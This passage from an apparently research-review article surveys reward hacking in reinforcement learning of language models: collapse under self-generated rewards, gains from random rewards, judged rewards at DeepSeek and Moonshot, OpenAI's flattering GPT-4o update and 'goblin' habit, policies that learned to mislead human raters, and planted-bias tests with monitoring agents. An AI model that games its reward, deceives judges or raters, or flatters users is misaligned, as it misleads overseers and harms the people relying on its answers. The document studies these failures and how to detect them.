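He et al. trained on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Accuracy held up with 32 or 128 problems, but the policy hacked the reward with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. This probably explains why Zuo et al. saw stable training on sets as small as 30 questions.

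With 30 questions, the policy soon agrees with itself on each one. All responses to a question then earn the same reward, and learning stops. In a large set, the policy still disagrees with itself on some questions, so any habit that raises agreement on all of them keeps earning reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models this mathematically. A parameter that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for one number, receives the reward signal from every problem at once, while a parameter specific to one problem receives it only from that problem. Removing the shared direction from a model prevented collapse, and restoring it caused the model to collapse again. The theory also includes an opposing effect, in which sharpening on one problem carries over to others and can make additional data harmless.

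In an extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority vote was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, the model consistently gave the same wrong answer each time it was sampled on a given problem, for all 32 problems. Its scores on AIME and AMC still improved, so it can't have learned those skills from the labels.

Several remedies weaken the link between the reward and the current policy. Shafayat and colleagues used the starting model's majority votes as labels and kept them fixed for the whole run. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. Giving the same answer to every question no longer earns a high reward, because the labels differ from question to question. A fixed reward was safer than a changing one here, which makes sense if updating a reward helps mainly by adding new information. *Co-rewarding* (2025)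 also separates the reward from the current policy and compares answers across different views of the same problem. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside information by checking answers with tools, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO dataset. The policy didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and it became about as accurate as one trained on the full set with real answers. They could pick the easy problems without an answer key by checking how large a share of the votes the most common answer got. But the average reward quickly approached 0.9, which left little to learn from, and they think a longer run could still collapse.

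Their simplest remedy was to stop training early. They held out 1% of DAPO with its answers, about 170 problems, which was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on every test. For medical advice or an essay, experts would have to grade the held-out responses again at each checkpoint. Voting is also hard to apply to such tasks, because two good essays have no final answer in common.

He et al. got much better results from having the model check its own answers than from a confidence reward. They used the Countdown puzzle, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Such an expression is hard to find but easy to check. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, then recovered, and the policy kept improving. An instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B went from just above 60% to over 80%. This is good evidence for self-checking where checking is much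 easier than solving, but a program can also check Countdown answers.

### Random rewards that raised scores

A rise in accuracy under a self-generated reward suggests that the reward carried useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, show that it may not have. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, some of them worthless, and Shao and colleagues report these gains on MATH-500:

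| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen model's release.

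*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to GRPO's clipping. Random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, so without clipping the changes should cancel out. If clipping takes effect once a probability has changed by 20%, the limits for a token with a probability of 0.9 would be 0.72 and 1.08. Because a probability can't exceed 1, clipping can block decreases for that token but never increases, and likely tokens become more likely. Random rewards would then amplify whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code that it doesn't run, and Shao and colleagues found that the share of its responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. If that habit helps with mathematics, accuracy rises too. Llama and OLMo2 may have no equally useful habit to amplify.

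*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily on these, while random and wrong rewards produced at most small, unstable gains. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory caused the gains on MATH-500, because the new problems were long calculations, which differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new.

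*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, and argues that contamination can't be the whole explanation because its training problems don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. Qwen could still have seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* also describes an explanation based on the model's strength, in which random rewards can help strong models outside the Qwen family. It considers the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

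The prompt also matters. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. So the starting model and the wording of the prompt can determine the result even when the reward contains no information.

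On MATH-500, majority voting beat random rewards by less than 6 points when used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain from majority voting may therefore not depend on the vote being right, so a run with random rewards is a useful control. Zuo and colleagues' 15-point gain with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is better evidence for voting, because random rewards have done little for Llama models.

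## What laboratories report from deployed models

Companies that train models for the public also use judged rewards, usually alongside verifiable ones. Many of their models are far larger than those in the experiments above, and millions of people use them, vote on their answers and complain about their faults. But each company decides what to publish, and most describe the finished model and rarely show how its quality changed during training.

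### 400 steps of preference rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the reasoning model of that name. The team first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps using only rule-based checks of mathematics, code and logic. They did not use learned reward models for this training because they had seen policies hack them in large runs, and because retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computation.

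R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote poorly and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The process for R1 itself therefore had more stages:

1. The base model learned from a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards improved its reasoning.
3. Supervised training on about 800,000 examples added writing and open-ended questions.
4. A second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. Rule-based rewards covered the reasoning tasks, and preference rewards for general requests came in only for the last 400 steps.

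Guo and colleagues trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than a point. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length so that the reward model couldn't learn to favour longer ones. During reinforcement learning, the helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while a separate safety reward model also scored the reasoning.

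Guo and colleagues found that, even with these precautions, training for more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. They published a graph showing the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls. Large developers rarely publish a proxy reward alongside an outside measure.

Codeforces problems come with tests, so the decline doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But they test programming, while the reward was for helpful answers to general requests, so the curve is more direct evidence of a loss on other tasks than of a loss of helpfulness. Coding scores can also fall after a welcome change. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers rewarded reasoning that stayed in one language, which made it easier to read but slightly lowered coding performance, a trade-off they accepted. They attribute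 the decline under the helpfulness reward to reward hacking, but their account of that run includes no human ratings of the general answers.

The released model gained a lot in the final stage:

| Benchmark | Before the final stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
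| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Preference rewards probably account for most of the gain on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, because the earlier stage of reinforcement learning, which didn't use them, had raised AlpacaEval by only 5.7 points and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. The Codeforces rating also rose in the final stage, so 400 steps with preference rewards did not visibly damage it, although the rule-based training in the same stage could have hidden some damage.

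Both large gains were on benchmarks graded by GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek-V3 had also used Arena-Hard's prompt format to judge the reward model's training pairs, so the reward was closely related to one of the tests. Human votes are better evidence. On January 24, 2025, a week after its release, R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model, after a correction for style. But the voters saw only the finished model, so their votes can't show how much the last 400 steps contributed.

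R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 26 times as many steps as R1 trained on preference rewards. Guo and colleagues say that for tasks without a reliable reward, they relied on supervised data from human annotators and deliberately limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. They call extending reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing "an open challenge".

### A critic that learns from checkable answers

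The Chinese company Moonshot AI had its model judge its own writing. A policy that rewards itself for agreement or confidence has nothing outside itself to correct it, but Moonshot's critic also learns from tasks that programs can check. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's technical report, describes the method:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to judge responses from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
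2. During reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to a general prompt, such as a request for a story.
3. Acting as the critic, it compares the responses in pairs using rubrics, and its rankings supply the reward.
4. On other prompts, such as mathematics problems, programs check the policy's latest responses. Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the critic.

If the critic ranks a fluent but wrong solution above a clumsy correct one, the program's check reveals the mistake, and the update makes the critic less likely to repeat it. Moonshot expects this improvement to carry over to tasks that no program can check, so that the critic's judgments improve along with the policy.

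Some of the critic's improvement on mathematics probably carries over to other tasks. A critic that gets better at spotting a faulty step in a proof may also notice a contradiction in a research report. But the answer to a mathematics problem can't show whether a story's ending works, and a policy could learn a trick in its stories that never appears in its mathematics. In its account of the method, Moonshot doesn't compare the critic with one that lacked these updates, so outsiders can't tell how much they helped.

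The critic's rubrics also bar responses from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why they are good responses. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a pairwise judge relied on such explanations. For tasks with detailed instructions, Moonshot added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have complied. Rules like these can stop only the tricks that developers already know about.

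Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may make the model sound more certain than it should. They penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and they reward a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. A more accurate critic would not correct this, because the rubrics themselves reward the wrong behaviour. The problem would matter most for questions like medical ones, where a good answer often has to say what remains uncertain.

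Moonshot limits other side effects through the training procedure. Each kind of task has a maximum length, and responses that exceed it lose reward, which discourages padding. Training also includes a set of hand-picked examples, so that the model doesn't lose older skills. The update itself differs from GRPO's. It minimises the average of

(reward − group mean − τ × log(new probability ÷ old probability))²

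where the probabilities are those of the whole response under the new policy and the previous one, and τ sets how cautious the update is. For a single response, the expression is zero when

new probability ÷ old probability = e^((reward − group mean) ÷ τ)

This update does not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in score stay small. GRPO treats the top responses in the two groups from the earlier example alike, but this update separates them. With τ = 1, the response that scored 9 when the others scored 2 is 5.25 points above its group's mean, and the target is to make it about 190 times as probable. The response that scored 9.0 when the others scored 8.9 is 0.075 points above its group's mean, and the target is an increase of only 8%.

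K2's critic may lose some of this advantage because it ranks responses. A ranking records which response is better but not by how much, so a response that is only slightly better could still earn a large reward, depending on how Moonshot converts rankings into rewards.

The finished K2 model did well with both language-model judges and people. On Arena-Hard's second version, it scored 85.0% in creative writing and 54.5% on hard prompts. Liu and colleagues' pairwise policy, which had learned to deceive judges, scored higher on both parts, so these figures alone are weak evidence of quality. By July 17, 2025, K2 was the top open model and fifth overall on Chatbot Arena, with more than 3,000 blind votes. Because people cast those votes, the ranking is much harder to explain by deception of a language model. But the votes reflect everything in K2's training, including its supervised examples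 and verifiable rewards. Moonshot also reports open-ended results only for the end of the run, so they would not reveal a turning point during training.

A smaller study, *RLVP* (2026), gives reason to doubt that self-criticism works as a reward. It used the same model as policy and critic on tasks with procedural rules, such as reading a file before overwriting it. The critic caught faults that were plain in the text but missed nearly all of those it could find only by keeping track of earlier actions, even when it was given the rules.

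In one test, the critic caught every real violation, but training on its verdicts still achieved nothing. A fixed rule that assigned credit the same way worked with every random seed. Freezing the critic made no difference, so the researchers attribute the failure to its false alarms, which occurred about 6% of the time. If each faultless response has an independent 6% chance of a false alarm, 39% of groups of eight such responses will contain at least one. The policy then learns to avoid something harmless. Moonshot's updates may make such errors rarer on tasks that resemble the checkable ones, but *RLVP* shows that a critic can be good at finding faults and still be useless as a reward.

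### Specialists merged into one model

By 2026, DeepSeek had changed its training method. Its V4 models became available on April 23 that year, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. On the models' download page, DeepSeek describes two stages of post-training. It first trains separate specialist models with supervised examples and GRPO, then merges their skills into one model through on-policy distillation.

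In on-policy distillation, the model to be released (the student) writes a response, and a specialist model (the teacher) assigns probabilities to each possible next token at every point in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on its own text, including its mistakes, whereas ordinary supervised training shows it only finished examples.

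Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that the specialist subjects include mathematics, coding, instruction following and work as an agent, and that there are more than ten teachers. It also reports that DeepSeek replaced ordinary reward models with a generative reward model, a kind of judge, for tasks that are hard to verify. The judge needs less human annotation but still depends on data built around rubrics.

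Training specialists separately could help with the problem that Guo and colleagues saw in R1, where a reward for helpfulness rose as programming got worse. If only some specialists train on judged rewards, a flawed judge can't directly damage the coding specialist, and the developer can stop training each specialist at a different point. But distillation trains the student to imitate the specialists, so if one of them has learned a behavior that its judge wrongly rewards, the student will probably learn it too, even though that judge never scores the student.

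A judge alone also doesn't make longer training safe. Raychev and colleagues' policies overoptimised generative judges, as did most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained. The *DeepSeek V4* technical report includes evaluations of Chinese writing and white-collar work, which are closer to ordinary use than mathematics is. Evaluations of a released model can show that the process produced something useful, but finding out whether its judged rewards had stopped helping would require running the same evaluations on earlier versions of the specialists.

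### User approval and the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, though users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

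A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than a candid one on the main reward but 0.5 points higher on user approval, and that training adds the two scores with these weights:

| Change | Weight of main reward | Weight of user approval | Flattering answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Add user approval | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
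| Weaken the main reward | 0.7 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.04 |

The candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but training starts to favour flattery when both are made, so a developer who tests each change separately would find nothing wrong. OpenAI did not publish its real weights and called its explanation an early assessment, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

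Before release, the update went through several kinds of review:

- **Offline tests.** Scores on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests required for a release measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.
- **User trials.** A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Some said the model felt slightly off. Flattery was not on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

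OpenAI released the model because users responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. Its user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial partly measured the same thing as the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well in it, just as a policy that has learned to fool one judge often does well with another. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't come from a fixed test or from users' immediate reactions.

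The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the mistake to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The company said it would change how it collects feedback and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what the company wants, but it takes longer to measure, and people can remain satisfied with advice that harms them.

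In the longer account, OpenAI also promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. Most of these changes affect the review of a finished model. They don't improve the reward, but they make it more likely that someone will notice the effects of a bad one before the public does.

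The episode shows that human approval can fail as a reward in much the same way as a model's score. OpenAI published no measurements of flattery at different stages of training, so there is no way to tell when the problem began or whether the update improved for a while before it got worse.

### How the goblins spread

One of OpenAI's remedies was to let users choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. Training for one of these, called "Nerdy", led OpenAI's models to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and the cause took months to trace (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI counted these words only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked to include them in a check of verbal habits, and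 the increases did not seem alarming.

The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses. The personality's instructions explain part of this, since they told the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. But OpenAI suspected that training was adding to the effect, because mentions had increased from one model to the next.

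It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to the responses with creatures. Nobody had intended that. The habit then spread as follows:

1. The reward gave high scores to playful responses, and some of these happened to mention goblins.
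2. Reinforcement learning made such responses more likely when the Nerdy instructions were present.
3. Mentions also increased when the instructions were absent, even though the reward did not apply there.
4. OpenAI used responses written by its models as examples for supervised training.
5. Those examples made the model still more likely to mention goblins, including in responses that could later become examples themselves.

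The third step happens because a policy uses the same weights for every request, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely elsewhere. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in Nerdy responses and in the others. For example, if they doubled from 10 to 20 per thousand Nerdy responses, they might also double from 0.1 to 0.2 per thousand of the others. The second increase is tiny, but there are 39 times as many of the other responses.

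Reusing the responses lets the habit continue after the reward that caused it is gone. Filtering examples for quality might not help, because one mention of a goblin does no harm to an otherwise good answer. The increase from one model to the next can also look small. If mentions start at one in 10,000 responses and double with every new model, they reach 32 in 10,000 after five new models, although no step adds more than 16.

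OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 then fell. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised training data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits, but found that most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

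As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to talk about these creatures, or animals in general, unless they are clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. Such an instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model.

There is strong evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words, and the parallel increases are good evidence that the habit spread to other settings within a single training run. How GPT-5.5 acquired the habit is less certain. It could have learned it from the examples in its data, but OpenAI's account doesn't rule out a contribution from GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning. Separating the two would require training a second model without those examples.

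OpenAI could trace this habit by searching for a word. A word search would not find a tendency to sound too confident or to leave the least welcome risk out of medical advice, and a user who saw one such answer would have no reason to complain. People noticed the flattery and the goblins in ordinary conversation, so published accounts like these probably underrepresent faults that are harder to see.

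## How to test whether the gains are real

Faults that users don't notice can only come to light in a planned experiment, and an experiment needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "Training is stable" is too vague. A testable version would be:

> Over 2,000 training steps, quality on held-out tasks, measured separately from the reward, ends no more than 3 points below its peak in at least four of five runs, and scores on a named set of other tasks fall by no more than 2 points.

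These numbers are examples, but the developer has to choose the actual ones before the run. The test needs margins because a finite experiment can only rule out a fall in quality larger than some stated size. It can't show that quality didn't fall at all.

### The parts of the test

Each part of the test excludes a different false conclusion:

1. Fix the training length in advance. Otherwise a run that stopped before its turning point passes for a stable one. In a set of experiments described below, hacking began anywhere between step 68 and step 478, so a run of 120 steps would have missed three of the six cases.
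2. Score checkpoints throughout the run, including the last. A finished model that beats the starting model may still be worse than it was halfway through, and a report of the best checkpoint alone hides every decline.
3. Keep the reference score out of all decisions about the run. If the developer uses it to pick the learning rate or the stopping point, some of the measured gain comes from choosing whatever that score happens to favour.
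4. Use new prompts with new rubrics. A policy that has learned the quirks of criteria it met hundreds of times can otherwise pass for one that gives better advice.
5. Measure other abilities, such as factual knowledge, variety and following simple instructions. A real gain in one place may have cost more somewhere else.
6. Repeat the whole run with different random seeds, so that one lucky run doesn't pass for a reliable method.
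7. Read a random sample of outputs from every stage. The policy that deceived two reasoning judges had a rising reference score while it refused what users asked for.

Measuring how far quality has fallen from its peak can mislead, because the highest score in a noisy series is usually too high. Suppose quality stays flat while the developer scores 20 checkpoints, each on a fresh sample of 400 prompts with a pass rate near 50%. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the best of the 20 will be 4.7 points above the true value on average. The final checkpoint will then seem to have fallen by that much. The developer can avoid this error by using half of each checkpoint's prompts to find the peak and the other half to measure the fall.

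### Why a falling curve is better evidence than a gap

Suppose the training judge accepts 80% of a policy's answers and a reference judge accepts 60%. The policy may have learned to exploit the training judge, or the reference judge may be stricter, in which case the gap existed before training. The gap can even widen while the policy steadily improves, if the reference score rises more slowly than the reward.

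A reference score that falls while the reward rises is harder to explain away. Let q be the share of answers that are good, s the share of good answers that the reference judge accepts, and f the share of bad answers that it accepts. Then

share accepted = s·q + f·(1 − q) = f + (s − f)·q

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an example in which the judge accepts 90% of good answers (s) and 30% of bad ones (f). If q is the share of answers that are good, the judge accepts a share of 0.3 + 0.6q. Despite the judge's many mistakes, this share can fall only if q falls, as long as s and f stay the same. A constant bias changes the height and steepness of the curve but can't make it turn downwards.

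The argument fails when the judge's errors change along with the policy:

| Checkpoint | Good answers | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Later, quality falls, judge's errors unchanged | 40% | 90% | 30% | 54% |
| Later, quality falls, answers more persuasive | 40% | 90% | 50% | 66% |
| Later, quality rises, judge dislikes the new style | 60% | 70% | 30% | 54% |

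The third row is a hidden decline and the fourth is a false alarm. Hidden declines are probably more common, because training favours answers that a judge wrongly accepts, and different judges often have the same weaknesses. So a curve that keeps rising is weaker evidence of improvement than a falling curve is of decline. A false alarm can still occur, for instance when a policy's answers get longer and the reference judge penalises length.

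*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction for the judge's errors may not hold equally well for both. This also applies to comparing two checkpoints from one run. To correct the scores, a developer has to estimate s and f separately at the peak and at the end, using answers labelled by people or an answer key. This takes a lot of labels. With 200 labelled bad answers at a checkpoint like the one in the first row, uncertainty about f alone gives the estimate of q a standard error of 2.7 points.

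The reference judge should come from a different model family from the policy, and preferably from the training judge as well, because judges tend to be overconfident about answers from models in their own family, according to *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026). This can reduce the problem, but some shared errors will remain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

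### Human raters can be misled too

Human judges also have values of s and f, which can change with the policy, although developers often treat human judgement as the truth when no program can check an answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this change in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with answer keys so they knew which accepted answers were wrong.

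In the first task, the policy read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters could see the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the policy wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests. The 35 raters for the reading task were experienced readers hired online, and the ten for the programming task were students who knew Python. For each task, raters judged the policy's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had written each answer. No rater saw the same question twice, and raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

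The training rewards imitated human approval. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. After training with PPO, the results were:

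| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two possible answers is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

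Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible or lazy raters caused the rise in errors. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three settings. On the reading task, raters used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained policy. On the programming task, they took slightly longer to judge the trained policy's work (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers trained on correctness itself, the policy got better at the task and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

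### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. During training, the policy received only about 480 tokens of each story, which in 86 to 88% of examples was not enough to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In their reproduction, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

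Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories for both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. The reward rose as before, but accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%.

They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their results support only part of this claim. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but either the newer model or the reasoning seems to have prevented the decline. They had too little computing time to test the two separately.

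Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They say that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The original paper mentioned neither choice and described the setup as standard practice.

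The critics did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three settings. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut off because they exceeded the policy's input limit, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that setting. So the study is still good evidence that raters under time pressure can accept more wrong answers from a policy after training, but it is poor evidence about how often well-built training has this effect, and its percentages are not a reliable forecast.

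### What expert raters need

The experiment does show which conditions a human reference score depends on, the most obvious being time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but the raters had only three minutes. To set a better limit, a developer can give raters some answers with known errors and raise the limit until extra time no longer helps them find more. The known errors should come from late checkpoints as well as early ones, because an hour may be enough to find a clumsy mistake but not one supported by a persuasive argument.

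Raters need sources to check claims against. One trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics about the savings from open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. A physician grading medical advice should have the guidelines and drug references at hand, and a separate "could not verify" option so that unchecked claims don't count as correct.

Blinding means hiding the training step and the reward, and putting the answers in random order. Raters can still recognize a late checkpoint by its style, so it helps to ask them which answer they think came from the trained model and check whether they guess better than chance. But blinding doesn't help people notice a trick they aren't looking for. In a blinded check for *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, five of the researchers used a definition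 of a particular trick to label whether it appeared in each of 120 responses, and pairs of them agreed on 85% of the labels on average. The testers who tried the flattering GPT-4o had no such definition and could say only that the model felt slightly off.

Answers often get longer during training, so the effect of length should be tested separately. Experts should compare answers from the earlier and later checkpoints written under the same word limit. This is better than comparing only pairs of answers that happen to be equally long, which discards the prompts on which training changed the policy most. If the later checkpoint wins without a limit but not with one, most of its advantage comes from writing more. The developer should report results with and without the limit, since users will read the answers at their full length.

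### A judge with a planted bias

If a test finds no reward hacking, perhaps there was none, or perhaps the test can't detect it. A positive control separates the two: the developer creates a known case of hacking and checks that the test catches it. The paper with the blinded check describes a setup for this called CHERRL. It adds a bonus to the score from an ordinary judge:

proxy reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

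Researchers can plant a feature for training to reward, such as certain favourite words, warm closing wishes, praise for the answer itself or a fixed layout. A second judge scores answers for that feature, and training maximises the sum of this score and the ordinary one. The researchers also track the ordinary score separately, so they can see when it diverges from the sum. They date the start of hacking to the step at which the sum has risen clearly above the ordinary score and the feature has become common among top-scoring answers.

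They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, instruction following and health, with each of the four biases in turn. The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight settings. It tended to find a bias sooner when the favoured feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Training reinforced the feature along with the good answers, and the bonus then reinforced it further. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that the earliest hacks may also be the hardest to tell from improvement.

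The benchmark scores after training on health prompts show why a control run matters:

| Training reward | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Ordinary judge | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| With bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| With bonus for warm wishes | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Two of the three hacked policies still beat the starting model on HealthBench, so a before-and-after comparison would have counted them as successes. Only a comparison with the run that used the ordinary judge shows that hacking prevented most of the possible gain. Arena-Hard scores barely reflected this loss. After training on instruction following, the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard than the run without a planted bias (10.5 against 8.5), but lower on IFBench, a test of following instructions (23.7 against 33.3).

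The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the step where hacking began, without seeing the ordinary judge's separate score. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the trick is, and then narrows down when it started. With its better underlying model, the agent's estimate was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged samples from 16 fixed steps, one step at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Because hacking occurred in all six runs, this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

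A developer could add a planted bias to a copy of the real reward, train on that copy, and see whether the resulting run fails the whole test, as it should. The test needs to pass this control, but passing isn't sufficient, because planted biases are simple and easy to describe, the ordinary judge has unknown biases, and a real policy may find something that nobody would have thought to plant.

### Other controls and cheaper methods

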